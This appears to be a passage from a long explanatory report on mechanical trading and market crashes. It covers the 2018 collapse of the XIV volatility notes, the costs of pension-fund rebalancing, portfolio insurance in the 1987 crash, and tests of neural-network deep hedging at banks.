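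A data fault made things worse by keeping the published value of XIV at about $24 to $27 between 4:09 and 5:09, when the note was worth little more than $4. Investors bought more than $700 million of notes in that hour, many apparently believing that XIV had survived.

The next day, Credit Suisse (2018) announced that it would end the notes, as the prospectus allowed once their value fell to 20% or less of the previous day's close. It paid holders $5.99 a note on 21 February. Investors had lost about $1.8 billion, while the bank said its hedges had protected it from any loss. The 20% rule was a loss limit, but it took effect after the loss and prevented holders from benefiting from any recovery. Set Capital's *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) estimates that the notes would have been worth about $30.88 by 6 March if the bank had not ended them.

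### How much of the move the funds caused

Option Strategist's *XIV* calls the note a scapegoat for the fall in share prices, because the Dow Jones index had already lost 1,175 points by 4 p.m. and the funds rebalanced only after that. This is a good argument about most of that day's fall in shares, but BIS did find some spillover, since dealers who sold VIX futures to the funds protected themselves by selling share futures.

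Judging by the value of XIV, about two thirds of the rise in VIX futures came in the 15 minutes after the stock market closed. The VIX rose 20 points that day, but only about the last three came in those 15 minutes, according to Option Strategist. The futures and the VIX should both reflect expected volatility, but the VIX depends on options, which the funds did not trade. The most likely reason for the difference is that the funds were buying futures, as were traders who had anticipated this.

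Todorov (2021), in *Passive Funds Affect Prices*, tested this idea more formally by using option prices to estimate what VIX futures should have been worth. Between the funds' launch in 2009 and early 2018, the nearest future traded 0.61 points above this estimate on average, and the gap grew when the funds had more to buy. On 5 February it exceeded 20 points. That figure is hard to take literally because the March future settled at about 28, which would imply a fair value below 8, lower than the VIX's record low. The finding that futures were overpriced is more reliable than the size of the gap. Todorov also calculated that potential rebalancing equalled 133% of the market in the two nearest futures, even though the holdings of long and inverse funds almost cancelled out.

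Other accounts are more cautious. *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (Maizels, 2018), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, attributes "some of the rise" in the VIX to rebalancing. Indexology Blog's *Decomposing Recent Volatility Events Part 2* (2018) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that volatility funds accounted for roughly 40% of open VIX futures contracts, and points out that other institutions also had reasons to buy. The investors suing Credit Suisse claim that a 4% fall in shares would normally have raised futures by 15% to 25%. If rebalancing caused the rest of the rise, k was between about 0.74 and 0.84, but this calculation attributes the effect of everyone else's purchases to the funds.

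The lawsuit also depends on Credit Suisse's intent. The investors allege that the bank knew from volatility spikes in 2011, 2015 and 2016 that its hedging moved the futures market, and that it kept selling notes to profit from the next spike. A week before the crash, the bank offered another 16.3 million notes and stated in the prospectus that it had "no reason to believe" its hedging would materially affect the index. It maintains that its trades were legitimate hedging. The appeals court revived part of the case in 2021, and the investors filed a new complaint in March 2026.

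### The cost of predictable rebalancing in pension funds

Pension funds and balanced funds trade against price moves, so they don't create this feedback loop. Their trades are still predictable, and *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* (Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone, 2025) estimates that this costs them about $16 billion a year in the United States.

They could not observe most funds' trades directly, so they simulated a 60/40 portfolio of US shares and government bonds for every day from 1997 to 2023. One version rebalanced at the end of each month, and the other used tolerance bands of up to 2.5 percentage points. They tested whether the portfolio's distance from its target predicted the next day's returns, after controlling for price trends, volatility and economic news. When shares were overweight by one standard deviation (a typical deviation), they fell by about 0.17% the next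 day. The effect almost disappeared within two weeks, which suggests that the sales reflected little new information about the shares' value. Data on futures positions and fund flows also showed institutions selling shares at the times the simulation predicted.

The cost estimate multiplies the price effect by the size and number of trades. When shares are one percentage point overweight near the end of a month, they lose about 0.39% against bonds the next day. A fund that trades 1% of its assets at such prices twelve times a year loses about 0.05% of its assets annually. The estimate for tolerance bands is 0.11%. Harvey and colleagues apply the average of the two, 0.08%, to $20 trillion of US retirement assets. That total includes individual retirement accounts, whose owners may seldom rebalance, so the estimated cost in dollars is much less certain than the price effect.

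Jonathan Parker, an economist at MIT, finds the price effect credible but the evidence indirect. In *Discussion of “The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing”* (2026), Parker notes that the researchers chose the width of the bands and the month-end window partly by what predicted returns best, which makes the results look statistically stronger than they are. Parker also considers the cost small compared with that of holding a fixed 60/40 target whatever the state of the market.

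Pension funds seem to know about the problem. Harvey and colleagues presented their results to 16 public pension funds with about $2 trillion in assets. One participant said it would be easier to have the fund's own traders exploit the pattern than to persuade its investment committee to change the policy.

### Why limits on one account don't help

Each of the trades on 5 February was consistent with the mandate behind it. A hard block on large orders would have left a fund's hedge unfinished and possibly made its position more dangerous. At 4 p.m. an inverse fund that had started the day with $100 was short $133 of futures and had $67 left. If a limit had stopped it from buying, a further rise of about 50% in futures prices would have wiped it out, and a larger one would have left it in debt. The danger came from the combined size of the funds' orders relative to the futures market, which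 a limit on one account doesn't measure.

A cap on fund size would address this directly, because the rebalancing trade is proportional to the fund's assets. The cap would have to depend on the number of futures outstanding, and it would have to cover all issuers together, because investors could otherwise move to a competitor's product. An issuer acting alone also has little reason to stop selling. From mid-2016 Credit Suisse could require buyers of new notes to supply it with hedges, but this did not limit the number of notes. The hedges helped the bank escape losses, according to *XIV hedging rule helped protect Credit Suisse*.

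Spreading the trades over the day would reduce the rush at the close, but the fund's managers can't know the day's return in advance. If the fund buys at noon and the price falls by the evening, it has to sell again and misses its promised multiple. Cboe later moved the daily settlement of VIX futures to 4 p.m., when the stock market is still active. Pension funds have more freedom because they don't promise a multiple of each day's return. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, rebalancing once a month on a random day cut the cost to less than 0.01% of assets, though returns then strayed from the benchmark by about 0.35% a year. L&G (2025), an asset manager with an interest in selling such services, prefers to keep the schedule and use cash flows and derivatives to avoid the month-end rush.

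Disclosure is easy but has limited effect. Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen want issuers' market shares to be public so that regulators and investors can see concentration building up, according to a summary by the CFA Institute. However, traders could already estimate the funds' orders. *Vega volumes triple on Vix spike* reported that, after an earlier spike in volatility, a Société Générale analyst calculated that funds had needed to buy roughly 39,000 contracts at one close. Knowing the size of an order can attract sellers, but on 5 February it also led other traders to buy before the funds did. Disclosure would be more useful if an exchange or regulator had to act once the funds' share of the market passed a set level.

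Lowering leverage is the most dependable remedy because it shrinks the required trade. After the crash, the fund company ProShares cut the multiple of one volatility fund from 2 to 1.5 and that of SVXY from −1 to −0.5, according to ETF Strategy's *ProShares reduces VIX ETFs’ exposures following volatility blow-up*. In both cases L(L − 1), where L is the multiple, drops from 2 to 0.75, so each fund needs 62.5% less rebalancing per dollar of assets. The benefit disappears if a fund's assets grow to 2.7 times their former size. Regulators who limit leverage should set stricter limits on inverse funds, since a multiple of −2 requires three times as much trading as a multiple of 2.

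The formula applies to shares as well. Tuzun (2012), in *Are Leveraged and Inverse ETFs the New Portfolio Insurers?*, calculated that a 1% rise in the main US indexes made leveraged funds buy $1.04 billion of stock, and compared them to the portfolio insurers of the 1980s, whose attempts to replicate options created similar feedback. A leveraged fund on a single share concentrates its purchases in one company instead of spreading them over hundreds, as an index fund does. If the fund has a multiple of 2 and $1 billion in assets, it has to buy $200 million near the close after a 10% rise, which is a fifth of a normal day's trading in a company where that is $1 billion. A single share can also lose half its value in a day after a failed drug trial or an accounting scandal, which would wipe out the fund.

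## Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a service that firms sold to pension funds and other large investors in the 1980s. The firms promised to limit the losses on a portfolio of shares while still letting it gain when the market rose. Like the volatility funds in 2018, they sold after falls and bought after rises. Computers calculated the trades from a fixed formula, not a trained model, but people often placed the orders. Financial History (2018) describes a trader at Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, one of the insurers, holding a telephone receiver in each hand on 19 October 1987. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of 1929.

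### Imitating a put option

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at an agreed price, the strike, on a set date. A share and a put with a strike of $100 are together worth at least $100 on that date. In 1987 the market for puts on share indexes was too small to protect large portfolios, according to McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes*, so portfolio insurers imitated puts through their own trading.

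The imitation relies on delta, the amount by which an option's value changes when the share price changes by one dollar. If a share and a put together gain 54 cents when the share gains a dollar, then 0.54 shares and some cash will do the same, at least for a small move. In the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, the delta of a share plus a put is

N(d₁), where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

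S is the share price, K the strike, r the interest rate, σ the yearly volatility and T the time left in years. N(d₁) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below d₁. Delta is close to 1 when the share price is far above the strike and close to 0 when it is far below, so the insured portfolio moves from shares to cash as the market falls.

Suppose the share price and the strike are both $100, volatility is 20%, the put has one year left and the interest rate is zero. Then d₁ is 0.1 and delta is 0.54. The put is worth about $8, so the insured unit (one share and one put) is worth $108, and the insurer copies it with 0.54 shares and $54 in cash. If the price soon drops to $90, delta falls to 0.33 and the insurer has to sell about 0.2 shares. The table assumes a full year is left at every price.

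| Share price | Shares to hold | Value if the insurer trades all the way | Value if the price jumps there from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 0.72 | $114.3 | $113.4 |
| $100 | 0.54 | $108.0 | $108.0 |
| $90 | 0.33 | $103.6 | $102.6 |
| $80 | 0.15 | $101.2 | $97.2 |

In the last column, the price jumps to $80 before the insurer can trade. The insurer still holds 0.54 shares, and the portfolio is already worth less than the $100 it was supposed to guarantee.

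Imitating a put also costs money even when it works. If the price falls to $90 and returns to $100, the insurer has sold low and must buy back high. These losses replace the $8 premium for a real put, but nobody knows their total in advance because it depends on how much prices swing. A real put also obliges its seller to pay after a crash, whereas an insurer that copied one had promised only to follow a formula.

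### What the formula required and what insurers sold

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, reconstructed the crash from trading records. By the time of the crash, portfolio insurers were managing $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, an amount that had more than quadrupled during 1987. Most of them traded index futures, which are contracts on the value of a share index, because futures were faster and cheaper to sell than hundreds of individual shares.

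From Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October, the market fell about 10%. After a fall of that size, a typical portfolio insurance model required selling more than 20% of the portfolio, much like the 0.2 shares in the example. That meant selling at least $12 billion of the $60 billion in insured shares. Portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion, so they started Monday with at least $8 billion still to sell.

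| Insurers' sales | 14 Oct | 15 Oct | 16 Oct | 19 Oct | 20 Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures, $ billion | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Share of futures volume, without market makers | 14% | 19% | 26% | 43% | 38% |
| Shares on the New York Stock Exchange, $ billion | Not given | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Three portfolio insurers accounted for $2.8 billion of Monday's $4 billion in futures sales. The Brady Commission estimates that the formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the few days of the crash, and calls Monday's sales a small fraction of that.

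In some cases, the adviser only advised the client and did not control its trades. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. The client could have refused at any point, but this was a weak safeguard because it had bought the service to avoid relying on its own judgement in a falling market.

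### The missing buyers

Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, writes that every portfolio insurance programme needed low trading costs and continuous prices. When prices are continuous, a market falling to $90 passes through $99, $98 and $97 on the way, and the insurer can sell a little at each step if someone is willing to buy.

On 19 October there were too few such buyers. The futures exchange's market makers, who normally buy and sell all day and end it with small positions, bought only 1,743 more contracts than they sold, while portfolio insurers sold about 34,400. In New York, 187 stocks failed to open on time. S&P 500 futures fell 29% that day and at one point traded 20 index points below the shares they represented. Each point was worth $500, so an insurer that sold then gave up $10,000 on a contract worth roughly $110,000.

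Many portfolio insurers had mandates that allowed them to trade only futures. Clients had presumably set this limit to keep the insurers away from their shares, and it cost the clients little in normal times. In the crash, it forced the insurers to keep selling futures even though they were cheaper than the shares. Many investors who might have bought the cheap futures could not, because their mandates allowed only shares.

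Out-of-date prices added to the confusion. Shares that had not yet opened were still in the index at Friday's prices, which made futures look cheaper relative to shares than they were. Index arbitrageurs, who trade on gaps between share and futures prices, sold shares and planned to buy futures, but the shares sold for less than they expected. *Final Report* (1988), from a committee of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, found similar distortions at several other times on 19 and 20 October.

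Rubinstein reports that most programmes still kept their clients above the promised minimum, but that many did worse than expected. Programmes that were already about half hedged before the crash probably did better than more aggressive ones, which relied more on selling as prices fell. The wider harm is harder to measure. Pension managers who bought insurance had typically put more money into shares during the boom because they expected to be able to sell quickly. The Brady Commission calls this belief an "illusion of liquidity".

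### The dispute over cause

The commission thought that news had started the fall. The US trade deficit was larger than expected, and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for company takeovers. Mechanical selling by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds then made the fall much worse, and other traders sold because they could see that the insurers had more to sell. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes the cascade theory of how the futures and stock markets affected each other. In this theory, insurers push futures below the value of the shares, index arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, and the lower share prices lead insurers to sell again.

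Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, partners in a portfolio insurance firm that bore their names, objected that portfolio insurers' sales were too small to explain the crash. On 19 October, insurers sold only 0.2% of the US stock market by value. Prices fell by 20%, but standard theory suggests that sales of this size would cause a fall nearer 0.2%. Even so, in *Comments on the Market Crash* (1988), Leland and Rubinstein call the large-trader theory plausible and conclude that anyone who accepts it must reject the standard model.

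Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, do reject that model. They measured the price effect of more than 400,000 large orders in individual US shares from 2001 to 2005 and extrapolated it to the whole market. They assume that trading in a busy market runs on a faster clock. Large independent orders might arrive every four minutes in a medium-sized stock but every second in the market as a whole, so a sale equal to 5% of one day's volume is a much bigger event for the whole market. In simplified form,

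price fall ∝ σ × (Q/V) × (PVσ)^(1/3)

where Q is the number of shares sold, V the daily volume, P the price and σ the daily volatility. If the value of trading is a thousand times larger and volatility is the same, selling the same percentage of a day's volume moves the price ten times as much.

Portfolio insurers sold about $13.75 billion of futures and shares between 14 and 20 October. Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that this should have lowered prices by 12% to 17%, depending on the months used to measure normal trading. The Dow fell 32% from the 14th to its low on the 20th, so by this estimate the insurers' sales explain at most about half of the fall. The method is imprecise. It predicts a 46% fall for the crash of 1929, when prices fell 25%, and a 0.6% fall for the flash crash of 2010, when they fell 5%. Kyle also worked on the Brady Commission's staff, though Leland and Rubinstein had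 a larger stake in the answer.

The economist Richard Roll raised a different objection, that markets also fell in countries where portfolio insurance was rare. He compared 23 national markets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988), which complained that US investigators had ignored foreign markets. Among those 23, according to Roll's figures as reproduced by McGraw Hill, the US market fell 21.6%, Britain's 22.1% and Japan's 7.7%. In *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies* (1989), Roll argues that the similarity of the falls across countries casts doubt on any explanation based on a single country.

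The order in which the markets fell doesn't show whether the crash started in New York. London was already down 10% at midday on Monday, before New York opened. But a storm had closed London on Friday, so part of its fall was a delayed response to Friday's losses in New York, and US mutual funds were also selling in London. After New York crashed, London and Tokyo each fell nearly 15%.

Kyle and Obizhaeva reply that linked markets fall together, so heavy selling in one country can lower prices in another. This is reasonable, but it weakens their estimate, because treating foreign markets as part of the same market makes that market larger, and the same sales then move prices less. Doubling the volume in their formula cuts the predicted fall from 17% to about 11%. They acknowledge that they don't know which markets to include.

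Leland also pointed out that the market had crashed in 1929 without any portfolio insurance. Bruce Jacobs, a fund manager and critic of the strategy, answered in an interview with Derivatives Strategy (2000) that lenders forced investors to sell in 1929, which had a similar effect. Jacobs seems right. Leland's example shows that crashes can have other causes, but it doesn't show that portfolio insurance played no part in the 1987 crash.

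Some of the best evidence comes from Tuesday 20 October, when the futures exchange stopped trading for 50 minutes and most portfolio insurers could not sell. The Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After futures trading resumed, insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt also removed an alarming futures price from traders' screens, so portfolio insurance may not account for all of these swings.

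Roll's comparison rules out portfolio insurance as the only cause of a worldwide crash. The claim that portfolio insurers' sales were too small to matter is also hard to defend, because it depends on a theory of price impact that fits neither this crash nor the volatility funds' losses in 2018. Portfolio insurance most likely made a serious fall in US shares considerably deeper and faster, though nobody has measured the effect precisely.

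### Overseeing a fixed hedging rule

The formula worked as designed in 1987, so testing the code would not have revealed the danger. Investors needed a plan for a day when the hedge could not be traded. The last column of the first table shows how much the portfolio is worth if the market drops 20% before anyone can sell. An investor who cannot accept that value should hold fewer shares from the start or buy real puts for part of the portfolio. Developers of trained hedging policies later tried to include trading costs in the calculation, but no formula can make a sale when there are no buyers.

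The plan should also include a rule for when futures become too cheap, since a hard block would leave the hedge unfinished, as it would have for the volatility funds. Allowing share sales instead would get one investor a better price but move the selling pressure to the stock market. One client did this on 19 October, selling just under $1.1 billion of shares in 13 batches.

Investors and regulators also needed to know how many others were following the same rule. From the total sales it would require, they could have seen that insurers couldn't all sell at once. In the month before the crash, trading in index futures and New York shares together averaged about $20.6 billion a day. The $12 billion of sales that a 10% fall required was more than half of that. Under Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, sales of that size would lower prices by a further 15%, which would require still more sales.

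That total was hard to see because insurers were imitating puts rather than buying them. Heavy demand for real puts would have raised their price and warned everyone. Before the crash, Grossman had asked how such imitation might affect volatility. Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992), in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, model a market in which traders mistake insurers' purchases for a sign of good news, and prices fall once they learn how much of the buying was mechanical. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* describes proposals to find buyers for insurers' sales in advance, including a clearinghouse that would match insurers with buyers. The Brady Commission wanted records showing the final customer behind each trade in every major market. Such information is most useful before a fall, when investors can still reduce their insurance.

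Finally, someone needs the authority to suspend the rule. The client that sold shares in 13 batches stopped at about 2 p.m. on Monday, and the Dow recovered from 1,950 to 2,000 by 2:45, though delays in the exchange's order system were also holding back other sellers. Stopping a hedge is riskier for an investor than stopping a program that trades for profit, because the shares remain unprotected. Few investors will volunteer to take that risk when everyone else benefits from the reduced selling, so the Brady Commission recommended circuit breakers covering shares, futures and options together.

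## Hedging policies learned by neural networks

Portfolio insurers in 1987 followed a formula that assumed trading was free and always possible. Researchers have since trained neural networks to hedge options while accounting for trading costs and limits, a method called deep hedging. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. In deep hedging, the function takes in market data and returns the position to hold. The hedging rule comes from training instead of being written by a person, and it depends on the simulated market, costs, limits and measure of risk that people choose.

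### How the training works

*Deep Hedging* (2018), by Buehler, Gonon and colleagues at JPMorgan and ETH Zurich, sets out the method for training a neural network to hedge. Suppose a bank has sold a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed strike price on a set date. A program simulates many price paths for the share. On each simulated day, the network takes the latest market data and its current holding as inputs and returns a new holding. At the end of each path, the program adds up the gains on the shares and subtracts the trading costs and the payment to the option's buyer. It scores the results across a batch of paths with a risk measure, adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the score, and repeats the process with new paths.

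For example, the bank sells a two-day call with a strike of $100 for $1. On one path the share goes from $100 to $101 and then to $103, and the network holds 0.5 shares on the first day and 0.8 on the second. The shares gain $0.50 and then $1.60. Transaction costs of 0.1% on each purchase come to about $0.08, and the bank owes the buyer $3. The bank makes 2 cents. An untrained network might have held no shares, and the bank would then have lost $2.

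In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

ρ( p₀ − Z + Σ δₖ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − Σ cₖ(δₖ − δₖ₋₁) )

Z is the payment the bank owes at the end, and p₀ is the cash it received at the start. Sₖ is the share price on day k, and δₖ, which depends on θ, is the network's output for the number of shares to hold from day k to the next. The function cₖ gives the cost of a trade based on its size. The expression in the large brackets is the final profit or loss on one path, and the risk measure ρ turns the profits and losses on all paths into one number.

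Buehler and colleagues require ρ to be a convex risk measure, which means that a better outcome never needs more capital, that combining positions never scores worse than the average of their separate scores, and that an extra dollar of cash lowers the score by exactly a dollar. One such measure is expected shortfall, the average loss in, for example, the worst 1% of cases. Another is the entropic risk measure, (1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)], where X is the final profit, E is the average over paths and λ sets how risk-averse the bank is.

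The choice of risk measure changes the hedge that a network learns. In a simulated market without trading costs, Buehler and colleagues trained one network on the worst half of outcomes and another on the worst 1%. To find the risk acceptable, the bank would have to charge $1.94 for a call on a $100 share with the first network and $3.49 with the second. The second network had smaller extreme losses but a larger average hedging error. The first came close to the best hedge that mathematicians can derive for that market, which is good evidence that the training works.

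The method also extends to hedges that are hard to calculate by other means. Buehler and colleagues hedged options on five shares at once, with ten hedging instruments, after training a network for less than six hours on a laptop. All their tests used simulated prices, so the results don't show how such a network would perform in a real market.

### When it is better not to trade

Suppose a bank has sold calls on 100,000 shares with the terms used earlier for portfolio insurance: a price and strike of $100, 20% volatility and one year to run. Delta is 0.54, so the bank holds 54,000 shares. The price then rises to $101 and delta rises to 0.56. Under the delta rule, the bank must buy 2,000 more shares. If trading costs are 0.1% of the value traded, the purchase incurs $202 in trading costs.

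The purchase would remove some risk. The share typically moves about $1.27 a day, so a shortfall of 2,000 shares exposes the bank to a typical daily gain or loss of $2,540. If outcomes are normally distributed, the entropic measure of this risk is λ/2 times the variance. With λ at 0.00001 per dollar, that is 0.000005 × 2,540², or about $32. Paying $202 to remove $32 of risk for a day makes no sense, especially as the bank may have to sell again if the price falls back tomorrow.

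If the price instead jumps to $106, delta rises to about 0.65 and the shortfall is about 11,200 shares. Each share now costs 10.6 cents to trade, and buying the first one reduces the risk charge by 20 cents. The saving shrinks with each purchase and reaches 10.6 cents when the shortfall has fallen to about 5,900 shares, so the bank should buy about 5,300 shares.

This produces a no-trade band around delta, much like the tolerance band of a robo-adviser that trades only back to the edge of the band. The calculation makes the band too wide because it counts only one day's risk, even though shares bought today also protect the bank tomorrow. A network trained on whole price paths can take the later days into account.

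### Limits during training and limits on orders

A bank can also build its trading limits into the simulation. Buehler and colleagues give an example with vega, the change in an option's value when expected volatility changes. If the network outputs a trade with a vega of $50,000 and the limit is $20,000, the program cuts the whole trade to 40% of its size. The simulation continues from the smaller position, so any loss from an incomplete hedge counts in the score. A network trained this way can learn to start buying earlier because the limits will prevent it from catching up later.

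During training with a limit, slightly reducing a requested trade that is far above the limit doesn't change the permitted trade, so the result doesn't show which way to adjust the network's parameters. Buehler and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for the distance between the requested trade and the permitted one.

Some limits can be built into the network's structure. For example, a network can't sell shares short if its output can't be negative. In *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning*, Lucius, Koch and colleagues (2025) pass the network's output through a function that keeps every position between a fixed minimum and maximum.

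Other limits discourage a behaviour without preventing it. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to stop its network from gambling to recover earlier losses. The penalty is based on how often the hedge falls behind the option portfolio by more than the hedge's starting value. Such a penalty makes the behaviour rare on the simulated paths, but it doesn't block any trade, and the behaviour may return in a market that the simulation did not cover.

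A pre-trade control stops an oversized order whatever its cause, including a corrupted price feed, but it can't improve the hedge. If a bank trains a network with a limit of 20,000 shares a day and then sets a hard block at 10,000, the network's hedges will depend on trades that the block rejects. A bank therefore needs both a training limit and a hard block, and should keep them consistent. If the hard block is slightly above the training limit, an order that reaches it probably means something has broken.

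### Tests on S&P 500 options

François and colleagues report the largest gains. They hedged a straddle, which combines a call and a put with the same strike and pays out when the index moves far in either direction. Their network could trade the index and a second option. They trained it on 400,000 simulated paths and tested it on another 100,000, with trading costs of 0.05% for the index and 1% for the option. For a straddle worth $7.55, the network's typical error (root mean squared error) was $0.37. The error was $0.91 for delta-gamma hedging, a standard rule that also trades the second option to offset changes in delta, and $1.84 for delta hedging.

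A network that could trade only the index had a typical error of $1.46, which was larger than the standard rule's error when the rule could also trade an option. A bank that hedges only with shares may therefore gain more from adding an option than from using a network.

The historical test is less convincing. François and colleagues applied the policy to 296 straddles from 1996 to 2020, and it earned more than the standard rules with and without trading costs. But they had fitted their simulator to data from the same 25 years, so the network had trained on simulated paths that reflected the crises in the test period.

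Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026), in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set up their simulator with option prices from 2018 and tested the policy on S&P 500 options from January 2019 to July 2022. They compared it with a delta hedge and a delta-vega hedge, which uses a second option to offset changes in volatility. Trading costs were 0.01% on the index and 1% on the option. The table shows the standard deviation of the final profit or loss as a percentage of the starting index level, so lower values are better.

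| Year | Delta | Delta-vega | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2020 | 2.18 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 2021 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 2022 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| All years | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The learned policy performs best overall because of its results in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets. Outside 2020, it reduced variation by about 19% compared with the delta hedge, while the delta-vega rule reduced it by 28%. In 2022, its results varied more than those of the plain delta hedge. Colombi and colleagues still rank it first that year because their overall score also rewards average profit. That profit is weak evidence of skill, since the simulated prices had no trend or risk premium that the network could have learned to profit from. The test also covers only 15 separate periods of 60 trading days, and its 1,193 options shared the market movements of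 those periods.

The simulator clearly influenced the policy. The policy held an average of 0.77 units of the second option, compared with 0.70 under the delta-vega rule. In the simulated market, volatility always drifts back to a long-run level. Short-dated options therefore react more strongly than long-dated ones, and the hedge needs more of the long-dated option. The network hedged the same way on real prices, which helped in 2020 and may have hurt in calmer periods.

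In the purely simulated tests, the learned policy's advantage depended on trading costs. When trading the option cost 1%, the policy scored slightly worse than the delta-vega rule derived from the same simulated market. At 5% it scored considerably better, because the rule ignored trading costs. Banks would therefore gain most from learned policies where options are expensive to trade, as with options on single shares.

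### When volatility behaves differently

Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, trained networks directly on past S&P 500 option prices instead of simulated ones. The investor owned a call and sold the index short to offset it. For each test year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained a network on data up to two years earlier, selected a version using the year in between, and compared it with a delta hedge updated daily. The experiment included no trading costs. Training penalised daily losses and ignored the size of daily gains.

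In every year, the networks sold less of the index than delta required, by 0.009 to 0.052 units per option on average. This makes economic sense because expected volatility usually rises when the index falls. Higher expected volatility makes options more valuable, so a call loses less than the delta formula predicts and needs a smaller hedge. The networks scored significantly better than the delta hedge on their own objective in five of the nine years.

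In 2022 the networks scored significantly worse. The index fell 19.9% over the year, and on days when it fell, increases in expected volatility offset only 7.9% of the loss that the lower index caused in calls. Days on which both the index and the call fell made up 54.7% of the total. On those days the networks' hedge recovered 92% of the call's loss, while the delta hedge recovered about 101%.

In the following year, option prices tracked the index so closely that the delta hedge removed almost all the variation, and the networks' final results had about 70% more variance than the delta hedge's. Much of this variance came from unexpected gains, which the training objective did not penalise. The policy did what its training had rewarded, but it would not have satisfied a bank that wanted steady results.

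These failures are harder to catch than coding errors because the networks were applying a correction that had worked for years. The rationale for it was sound until the relation between the index and volatility weakened. Training on more past data would help only if that data contained enough years like 2022.

### A simple rule that also counts costs

A delta hedge is easy to beat after costs because the delta rule ignores them. Whalley and Wilmott's 1997 formula for a no-trade band needs no training. *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (Kumar, 2026) compared this formula with three networks on Bitcoin options from the exchange Deribit. The test covered 11,546 one-day hedges between September 2023 and December 2024, with hourly trading and a cost of 0.05% for buying and then selling.

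| | Average loss | Average loss in the worst 5% | Trading costs | Trades per hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-trade band | $30 | $864 | $7.91 | 2.5 |
| Delta | $39 | $885 | $9.70 | 20.4 |
| Three networks | $47–51 | $966–995 | $9.43–9.97 | 20.4 |

The three networks lost more than both the band and the delta hedge, and they traded almost every hour even when Kumar added a heavy penalty for trading. The two networks that Kumar compared with the band did significantly worse. The evidence that the networks did worse than the delta hedge is weaker, and two of the three had slightly lower trading costs than it did. The test data came from only 16 separate days. Kumar also chose the width of the band by inspection, and in a calmer period in 2023 the band still reduced costs but no longer reduced losses.

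Kumar blames the small training set of 8,922 short hedges and the lack of a built-in rule for when to trade. It seems at least as likely that the networks did poorly because they did not receive their current holding as an input, so they had no direct way to calculate whether a trade was worth its cost. Buehler and colleagues include this input and found that leaving it out made the hedge worse when trading had a cost. Kumar's result is therefore a fair warning about poorly designed networks, but not strong evidence against the method.

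François and colleagues added an explicit no-trade threshold to their network and set its size through training. With a 1% transaction cost on the option, the threshold lowered mean squared error by about 6% for the network and by 25% for the delta-gamma rule. Part of the advantage that researchers attribute to networks can therefore come from comparing them with rules that trade too often.

The training objective matters as much as the benchmark. Lucius and colleagues describe their program as a hedge for S&P 500 exposure but reward it for the after-cost return on its own index position. A program trained this way learns to predict the market, and its results provide little evidence of whether it offsets the risk of an option. Checking only its position limits would not reveal that its mandate was closer to speculation than to hedging.

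### What is known about use at banks

JPMorgan is the best-documented case. *JP Morgan quants are building deep hedging 2.0*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, describes an existing "deep hedging engine" that works out hedges for one portfolio of derivatives at a time, and a planned successor that could hedge any portfolio of options. The successor uses a method, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, that values a position by its likely worth after the next trade. The research paper *Deep Bellman Hedging* (2022) lists a US patent filing by Buehler, Wood and a third inventor on optimising hedging strategies.

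A patent filing and an engine in development show serious interest, but they don't show how much real money the engine hedges, or whether it sends orders itself or only advises a trader. JPMorgan reportedly refuses to let AI decide trades, but this doesn't settle the question because the bank may not count hedging an existing position as deciding a trade.

There is little public evidence that other banks use learned hedging policies in live trading. None of the tests described above placed a real order, and most of the researchers work at universities. Banks have reasons to keep a successful hedging method secret, so some may use one without disclosing it. Without published results, outsiders can't check whether learned hedges work in practice.

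### Rules on model risk

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the main guidance on models that banks had followed for 15 years. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The agencies also withdrew several related documents, including a chapter of the OCC's handbook for bank examiners, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

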